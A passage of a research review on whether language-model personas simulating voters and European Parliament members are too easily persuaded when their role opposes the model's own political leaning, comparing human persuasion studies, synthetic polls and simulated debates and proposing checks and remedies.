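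This evidence concerns facts and arguments. Coppock distinguishes these from group cues (information about which groups support a policy), which can move the two parties in opposite directions. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested arguments and cues together, using 48 messages on 24 issues. Americans were no less receptive to an argument when their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side.

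Equal shifts in opinion can produce unequal vote switching, because people who are already close to changing their vote switch first. Coppock makes a similar point about surveys, where groups' measured answers can change by different amounts even if their underlying attitudes change equally. The extra switching by far-right personas would be realistic if real far-right members were as close to changing their votes as the personas are. That seems unlikely on an issue such as a nature restoration law, where the persona may be close to switching because of the model's own leaning.

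### Like-minded groups

People can also influence one another in discussion, the setting where simulated partisans have departed most clearly from what we might expect. In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England. Most of them discussed the government's new asylum and immigration plan for half an hour in one of 86 online groups of six to eight people. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups with only their own party's supporters or with equal numbers from both parties.

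Before the discussion, Conservatives rated their support for the plan at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and Labour supporters rated theirs at 2.2. Compared with those in mixed groups, Conservatives in like-minded groups became 0.54 points more supportive after the discussion, and Labour supporters in like-minded groups became 0.65 points less supportive. The two sides polarised by similar amounts, so there is no sign that one party's supporters were easier to persuade than the other's.

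The like-minded groups also moved apart compared with participants who had no discussion, by about 0.7 points for Conservatives and 0.9 for Labour supporters. This suggests that the difference didn't come entirely from mixed groups becoming more moderate. However, these figures are rough because only 20 Conservatives and 46 Labour supporters had no discussion.

The simulated Republicans became more moderate while talking only to each other, which is the opposite of what these real partisans did. Such a simulation isn't necessarily wrong, because Hobolt and colleagues describe other experiments in which like-minded people became more moderate after discussions with strong rules about respect and openness. A simulated discussion has to match the setting as well as the people, and language models are usually polite, which may make their discussions more like the ones with strong rules.

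Participants received no information about each other's parties, but 77% of Conservatives and 94% of Labour supporters in like-minded groups agreed that most of their group voted the same way. People can evidently infer party from what others say, and a model may be able to do the same with the anonymised speeches in the European Parliament experiment.

### Why legislators are different

A legislator's vote reflects more than personal opinion. In the European Parliament, political groups usually decide their position before the final vote and give members a list of how to vote on each item. Members who often ignore the list may lose influence in the group, and their national parties help decide whether they can stand again. Most of the bargaining that could change votes is over by the time a group's representative speaks in the debate.

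We would therefore expect speeches to change few votes, but we can't work out how few from voting records. They contain only the final vote, so a member who changed their mind during the debate looks the same as one who didn't. Even a vote against the group doesn't prove that a speech persuaded the member, who may be following a national party.

The reversed speeches make the comparison with humans even harder. If every group's representative had really argued the opposite side, the groups would probably have changed their voting lines and disciplined members would have followed, so real members might have switched more often than the personas did. If only the other groups' speeches had changed, perhaps hardly any members would have switched. Kreutner and colleagues reversed all the speeches at once, so we couldn't work out a single correct switching rate for their experiment even if we understood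 party discipline perfectly.

### People and models reading the same arguments

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared people and models more directly, though outside parliaments. It used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They then told eight models to play the person who wrote the post and decide whether each reply had changed that person's view.

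The models did only slightly better than chance. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so even GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time. Another person might also struggle to guess what would persuade a stranger, so low agreement alone doesn't show that models change their minds in an unusual way.

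The types of error are more informative. From the published error rates, we can work out how often two of the models accepted a reply:

| | Replies accepted |
|---|---|
| Real posters | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicting the poster's reaction | 20.4% |

GLM-4.7 was persuaded too rarely and Gemini too often, so not all language models are too easy to persuade. All eight models accepted fewer replies when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell by about three quarters. Playing a role can therefore make a model easier to persuade even when the role has no assigned politics. The study did not compare left-wing with right-wing posters, so it can't show whether the effect is larger when the role opposes the model's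 own bias.

People were more likely to accept a reply that brought in new material, while models were more likely to accept one that stayed close to the wording of the original post. A longer original post made both harder to persuade, but the effect was more than three times as strong in the models. If the length of a persona description has the same effect, a model may seem firmer when it plays a politician with a longer description, whatever the politician's politics.

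### Simulated people who yield to repetition

The forum data show only whether a person changed their mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked how people's views changed during a conversation. American participants rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-5, which argued against the side they leaned towards. They rated the claim again after each GPT-5 message and at the end.

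The 84 people in this analysis fell into two clusters, so an average would not describe either one well. Forty-four barely changed their views, while 40 changed theirs a lot, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the participants with three kinds of simulated target. The first was an ordinary language model with a starting belief in its prompt. For the second, the prompt also described related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention span, and how they bear on the main claim. The third, the belief-network target, stored these beliefs as probabilities outside the language model. A language model split each message into arguments and estimated which beliefs each argument supported and how strongly. A fixed rule then updated the probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply consistent with them.

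To see whether the targets responded to the quality of an argument, the researchers compared GPT-5 with a trivial persuader. This persuader only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. In one case, GPT-5's arguments moved the ordinary target's belief only from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, but repetition moved it to 0.920. The main results were:

| | Ordinary model | Model with belief description | Belief-network target |
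|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement under repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |
| Gap in movement between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |
| Human-likeness score (real people: 80.0) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Error in reproducing people's beliefs (using another person's answers: 0.1507) | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 |

The belief-network target looks much better in the first three rows, but another language model gave the human-likeness scores, and the errors in the last row are nearly identical. People would probably resist bare repetition, but the researchers didn't try the trivial persuader on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would move.

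One case closely fits the hypothesis about opposed personas. When the model with the belief description started out almost certain that felons should not regain the vote, GPT-5 moved it 0.92 points towards the opposite view. GPT-5 didn't move it at all when it started out almost certain that they should. A model that supports voting rights for felons by default would behave this way if it were pulled towards its default view, or if it gave more weight to arguments on that side. The average gap in the table doesn't show how common this is, because it ignores direction, and random variation would also produce a gap.

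The choice of target also changed which persuader seemed best. The researchers compared the trivial persuader, which uses repetition, with five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 405 conversations per persuader-target pair. The trivial persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary model, first with the model that had the belief description, and last with the belief-network target. Gemini was also much less persuasive with the belief-network target than with the others. A campaign that tested its messages on an ordinary model could therefore choose one that works mainly on that model.

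### What a human benchmark would need

A claim of excess persuadability needs a comparison between two gaps. If $m$ is how far personas move after reading an argument and $h$ is how far the people they represent move after reading the same one, the excess is

$$X = (m_{\text{opposed}} - m_{\text{aligned}}) - (h_{\text{opposed}} - h_{\text{aligned}}).$$

Suppose a model opposes a flat tax by default, so its Republican personas are opposed to its bias and its Democratic personas are aligned with it. If Coppock's article moved the Republican personas by 1.2 points and the Democratic ones by 0.5, the simulated gap would be 0.7. Among the real online workers, the gap between the parties was 0.59, so the excess would be 0.11. Without the human figures, we would attribute the whole gap to the model, even though most of it also exists among people.

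For the comparison, researchers would also need to present arguments on both sides, use personas that start with the same views as their human counterparts, and repeat the questions without new arguments to measure how much answers change by chance. For legislators, they would have to record voting intentions before and after the debate and keep the political group's position fixed while varying the arguments.

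None of the human studies above does this for members of the European Parliament. Coppock's policy professionals come closest, but they were American staffers, journalists and lawyers who read one article arguing one side of one issue, and they did not have to vote or answer to a party group. So Kreutner and colleagues' results can show that some personas switched more often than others, but not that they switched more often than the real members would have.

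## What does this do to simulated votes, polls and campaigns, and what reduces it?

If models are too easily persuaded when they play personas opposed to their own bias, how much this distorts a simulation depends on how many arguments the prompts contain. A single survey question contains almost none, while a long debate adds new ones every round.

### Which uses are most exposed?

One-off survey answers are the least exposed to persuasion, though they can be wrong for other reasons. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, created 1,000 personas per state for 14 Senate races and had GPT-6-sol estimate how each persona would vote. Five weeks before election day, the estimates missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 points for polling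 averages from the same day.

The estimates were also 5.7 points too Republican on average, although most audits find that models lean left. We can't take this error as evidence of the model's own view, because Verasight had calibrated the personas to the 2024 result and the polls were also 3.8 points too Republican.

A survey prompt can still contain text that works like an argument. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated American voters a short account of where Donald Trump and Kamala Harris stood on the economy, immigration and abortion. With 1,000 agents per state, it got the winner of the 2024 presidential election right in six of seven swing states. But across eight versions of the background text tested in Pennsylvania, all meant to be neutral, support for Harris ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%.

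Predicting votes from speeches is riskier because the arguments make up most of the prompt, as they did in the European Parliament experiment. Some researchers avoid the problem by not letting the agent decide how to vote. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents write position statements on behalf of lawmakers, but each agent first receives the lawmaker's real vote, on the grounds that no lawmaker would let an agent vote alone on national decisions. Such agents may be useful for drafting, but they don't cast a vote that a speech could change.

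Message tests are even more exposed, because they are meant to measure how far an argument moves people. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed two researchers, including Claudio Novelli, about focus groups made up of AI personas. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision matrix to help party strategists choose between simulated and human focus groups. The matrix covers the purpose of the research, the risk of using the results and how well real data support the simulation. For a message test, the real data would have to include data on people changing their minds.

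The polling company Ipsos tried AI personas during a British general election. Its *Marginal Moments* reports that four out of five personas switched to a candidate from a new party after reading statements by local candidates, while news summaries of the debates had little effect. Real voters may care about local candidates too, but we would need to compare the personas with people who had read the same statements to know how much of this switching was realistic. Ipsos warns that personas can't fully replicate human decisions.

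*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares personas with real people. In an earlier experiment, Americans had read one of four news-style passages, on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, and then rated government spending. The passages changed their ratings on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ratings changed by 0.64 for personas on Qwen3.8-27B and by 0.45 for personas on Gemma 4. These are averages over all the personas, so they show that the personas overreacted, but not whether the overreaction came from those whose politics opposed the model's bias.

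The Qwen personas reproduced the pattern of effects across passages and topics well, with a correlation of 0.85. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also describes evidence that GPT-4 can predict the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments. This suggests that simulated message tests are safer for ranking messages than for estimating how many people each would convert. The rankings can still mislead, because the best persuader in Moore and colleagues' study depended on the kind of simulated target.

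*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) avoids the left-right problem because it measures turnout, which gives personas no political side to abandon. Its simulated voters saw no extra message, an informational message or one with social references, while their profiles and network stayed the same.

Simulated debates with many rounds are the most vulnerable to this effect. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Korean agents discussed policy questions in groups of six. On six of seven questions, the groups ended with similar positions whether they started all on one side, all on the other or evenly split. In the real poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, support for finishing them barely changed during the three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2% of participants who chose a side. In the simulated discussions, support changed by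 up to 18 points, and a majority opposed finishing the reactors at the end with all six models.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations with four models. In each, agents on a small social network discussed one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds. When one agent tried to persuade the rest, average opinion generally moved away from the model's default view and towards the persuader's. When two agents argued for opposite sides, average opinion ended much closer to the default. Most political debates have two sides, so their simulated outcomes may depend heavily on which model the researcher picks.

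Excess yielding would be hardest to notice in coalition talks, where parties have to compromise anyway. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, PoliCon, in which models drafted compromises using 2,225 European Parliament records. Without steering, the models favoured the positions of dominant parties. Because this bias follows party power rather than left-right position, a researcher would need to sort personas by their party's power to find those that go against it.

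### Why accurate positions don't guarantee accurate changes

An accuracy score compares a simulation with reality under one prompt, while persuasion concerns what happens when the prompt changes. Two models can agree on the first and differ greatly on the second. Zhou, Xu and colleagues show this in Georgia, where they replaced the neutral background text with one that was critical of Harris. The table gives Trump's simulated lead in percentage points, calculated from their results:

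| Model | Neutral text | Text critical of Harris | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 version | +10.0 | +29.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | +1.6 | +7.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 | +11.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 version | −16.1 | −9.5 | 6.6 |

With the neutral text, the first two models both predicted the right winner in Georgia. But the critical text increased Trump's lead more than three times as much in one model as in the other. At least one of them must be wrong about how real voters would have reacted, and we can't tell which from the election result.

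Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested for political bias and for sensitivity to slanted text, but not whether models are easier to persuade when they play personas opposed to their own bias. Both of the slanted texts favoured Trump. The voters' profiles included religion and occupation but not party, so the results can't be split into Republicans and Democrats.

Other published simulations have similar gaps. *Digital Pantheon* cites the Political Actor Agent, which predicted 91.8% of legislators' roll-call votes correctly, but that figure measures only agreement with the actual votes. *Point of Order* (2025) checks, among other things, whether participants in a simulated civic meeting attempt a vote when the agenda calls for one. A meeting could pass that check even if every participant gave way to the first speaker. Kreutner and colleagues left a controlled test to others.

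*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* comes closer because it measures the default view on every statement and also tests swapping the persuaders' sides. However, its agents have no parties, and their starting opinions depend on their place in the network.

### A hypothetical campaign test

Suppose a campaign wants to know how a debate about a proposed law would affect 200 voters. All 100 left-wing voters support the law and read an argument against it. All 100 right-wing voters oppose it and read an argument for it. In reality, 5% of each group are persuadable. The campaign uses a model that supports the law by default, and 1% of its left-wing personas and 14% of its right-wing personas switch. All these figures are invented:

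| | Real voters | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters who turn against the law | 5 | 1 |
| Right-wing voters who turn in favour | 5 | 14 |
| Total converts | 10 | 15 |
| Final support for the law | 100 of 200 | 113 of 200 |

The simulation produces 15 converts instead of 10, and it shows a difference between the two sides that doesn't exist. The campaign would conclude that right-wing voters are 14 times as persuadable as left-wing ones and might spend its whole budget on them. It would also expect the debate to raise support for the law from 50% to 56.5%, when the real changes cancel out and support stays at 50%.

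The campaign might not notice the error if it checked only the total. With 138 left-wing and 62 right-wing voters, the same rates would produce about 10 simulated converts, the correct number. But about nine of them would be right-wing, compared with about three in reality.

Repeated rounds make the problem worse. Suppose the debate lasts five rounds, and in each round 14% of the remaining right-wing opponents and 1% of the remaining left-wing supporters switch for good. Only $100 \times 0.86^5 \approx 47$ right-wing personas would still oppose the law, and $100 \times 0.99^5 \approx 95$ left-wing ones would support it. Support would be 95% on the left and 53% on the right, a gap of 42 points.

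However long the debate lasts, only the same 5% of real voters in each group can be persuaded. Their support would be 95% on the left and 5% on the right, a gap of 90 points. The simulation would therefore show a deeply divided public as one where most people agree.

Real simulations may not lose personas at a steady rate. In the debates between Republicans and Democrats, most of the movement came in the first round. Simulations may also start with the parties too far apart. In the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one before anyone read a message. A simulated public can therefore begin too polarised and end too united, and it will look about right at some point in between.

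### How to check a simulation

Researchers can find out whether a simulation has this problem before they rely on it:

1. Measure the model's default view on each issue by removing the persona and keeping the rest of the prompt. Probabilities are more informative than a single answer. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, the score is $b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k (k-1)/6$, where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ on a seven-point scale. A result of 0.5 is neutral, and results near 0 or 1 indicate a firm default.
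2. Run identical prompts several times. When Bang and colleagues compared the answers real people gave ten days apart, 8.1% had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Several common types of persona on Qwen crossed it 14.9–18.1% of the time with no new information at all.
3. Include a condition without arguments. The persona can answer again after neutral text of the same length, or after writing down its own thoughts. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simply asking again changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, and between 5% and 30% across models.
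4. Give every persona arguments in both directions, so that right-wing personas read left-wing and right-wing arguments and left-wing ones do too.
5. Match the arguments for length and quality, and keep the apparent source the same. When the Korean study attributed an argument to the agent's own earlier turn, 81–93% of agents switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source.
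6. Compare opposed and aligned personas that start equally far from switching, and measure their movement in log-odds.
7. Repeat the test on models with different default views. If left-wing personas give way more on a right-leaning model, the cause is more likely to be opposition to the default than anything about right-wing roles.
8. Give real people the same arguments and subtract their movement.

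A made-up result shows why researchers need arguments in both directions as well as a condition without any. The figures are average movements in log-odds, and a plus sign means movement towards the model's default:

| | Argument towards the default | No argument | Argument away from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed personas | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Aligned personas | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

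Without an argument, the pull moves the opposed personas 0.3 towards the default. Arguments move them a further 0.9 in either direction, compared with 0.6 for the aligned personas, so they are also more malleable. But a researcher who tested only arguments against the default would see both groups move by 0.6, because the pull offsets 0.3 of the opposed personas' movement, and would conclude that they were equally easy to persuade.

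The researcher should also ask for each agent's position separately instead of inferring it from the conversation. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, researchers measured agents' positions directly and found shifts that the agents rarely stated.

### What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

A remedy has to close the gap between opposed and aligned personas, and making every persona firmer doesn't do that. If the campaign added an instruction that cut all switching by the same proportion, so that 5 right-wing personas switched instead of 14, the number of left-wing personas that switched would fall from 1 to about 0.4. The right-wing figure would be correct, but the total would be about 5 when it should be 10, and nearly all the personas that switched would still be right-wing.

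Reasoning before voting improved most of the model's predictions in the European Parliament experiment, but a full simulation took more than four times as long. Kreutner and colleagues did not compare vote switching with and without reasoning on the same model, so we don't know whether reasoning makes personas that oppose the model's bias less likely to switch their votes.

The confirmation-bias experiments showed that telling agents to resist contrary arguments can preserve disagreement, but this works largely by ordering them not to change. A milder instruction had a similar effect in the Korean study, where restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced later changes in all six models. In the nuclear simulation, telling agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final results closer to the real panel's, mostly because the agents took the side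 they were told to take.

A reader may not notice this rigidity in the transcripts. Two other models scored the discussions for justification, respect and responsiveness, and groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as groups in which 47% of agents did.

Another way to stop a persona switching is to make it more extreme. In the earlier example, a far-right persona at −0.5 changed its most likely vote after a push of 1. At −3, the same push would raise its probability of voting FOR only from 0.05 to 0.12. The persona's vote would look much firmer, but the persona would be just as responsive to the push as before, and its position might exaggerate the real politician's.

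Fine-tuning a model on partisan text changes its default view. A researcher could train one model for each party, so that each persona matches its model's default view. This requires access to the model's parameters, and the match could make personas too hard to persuade. If a language model wrote the training text while playing a partisan, as in the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the new model would probably also learn any stereotypes in that text.

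### Richer personas

Bang and colleagues found that giving personas longer life stories often adds noise. With only a demographic profile and a party, personas followed the party line too closely, and their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Life stories reduced these correlations on Qwen, but when the model answered twice, its answers were only 33–59% as consistent as people's.

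The researchers instead give each persona lasting differences from its party. They randomly assign it a level of political engagement and the importance it places on six values, such as tradition and security. On each issue, the prompt can also describe the persona as somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. Less engaged personas differ from their party more often, as political scientists have found among real voters. They then sharpen the model's answer probabilities and adjust them to match published survey totals for each party.

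With this method, Qwen's personas crossed the midpoint in 7.4% of repeated answers, close to the human 8.1%. Their reaction to the news passages fell from 0.64 to 0.39–0.48 standard deviations, which is still about four or five times the human effect. With the same settings, Gemma's personas crossed the midpoint in only 0.4% of repeated answers, which made them far more rigid than people.

Sharpening helps with repeated questions but can make arguments more powerful. It raises each probability to the power of $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

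$$\tilde p_a = \frac{p_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} p_{a'}^{1/\tau}}$$

With the researchers' setting of $\tau = 0.15$ and two options, this multiplies the log-odds by about 6.7. A persona that chose an option 60% of the time then chooses it 94% of the time, so its repeated answers usually agree. But if a message moves a persona from 45% to 55%, sharpening makes that a move from 21% to 79%.

The results for the news passages are consistent with this. For Qwen personas with only a demographic profile, sharpening and adjustment together increased the error in the simulated effects from 0.44 to 0.70. A persona can therefore answer consistently when asked the same question twice and still change its answer too easily in response to an argument.

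The method also requires researchers to name each issue area in the prompt and to have survey totals for the population they are simulating. Sharpening requires the model's answer probabilities, which the researchers could not get for GPT-6.1-Sol. This was a serious limitation because GPT-6.1-Sol's ordinary personas followed the party line more closely than those of the other two models.

### The dual-stream method

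Chu and colleagues developed QuirkyMind, a method for personas with unusual combinations of views. It gives the model each persona's backstory and the question as text, so the model can use the exact wording. A separate program also summarizes their meaning as a set of numbers, which changes little when the wording changes. The method converts these numbers into a few artificial words and adds them to the model's input.

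Training then alternates between two goals. The first is to bring the model's internal state closer to the answer $r$ that the real respondent gave than to the other available answers:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{s(r')}}$$

Here $s(r)$ measures how similar the internal state is to answer $r$, and the loss $L$ falls as the correct answer stands out more. The second goal is to put that answer into words. The main model stays fixed throughout, and small added components learn the final task.

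Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over seven survey topics rose from 28.8% to 40.7%, and the Qwen and Mistral models gained about 10 points. The largest gains were in politics, where Llama rose from 13.8% to 48.4% and Mistral from 13.8% to 47.2%. Without the first training goal, Llama's accuracy in politics fell back to 13.8%.

These political results may mean that training taught the models which answers are most common, rather than how to play individual people. In a simpler version of the method, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points. Two runs that scored 13.8% and 47.2% would give those figures, and 47.2% is also Mistral's score with the full method. If different models keep getting the same two scores, they may be giving one of two fixed sets of answers whatever the persona.

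The method may also exaggerate stereotypes. On a separate set of personas for everyday conversation, it scored 0.862 for exaggeration, compared with 0.725 for ordinary fine-tuning, although its replies were more varied. The method hasn't been tested against opposing arguments, so we can't yet say that it keeps models from being persuaded too easily.

### Explicit belief models

A belief network like the one Moore and colleagues built is the most direct remedy, because a fixed rule sets how far each argument moves the persona. In their tests, it halved the gap between arguing for and against a claim. A language model still rates each argument's direction and strength, and its political bias can affect those ratings, which could explain the remaining gap.

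The drawback is that each claim needs its own network. Moore and colleagues used 27, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each, and they acknowledge that this may be impractical on a large scale. Their networks also leave out trust between speakers and threats to a person's identity, both of which probably matter when partisans argue. And if an argument concerns a belief that the researchers left out, it may barely move the persona, even if it would have persuaded the real person.
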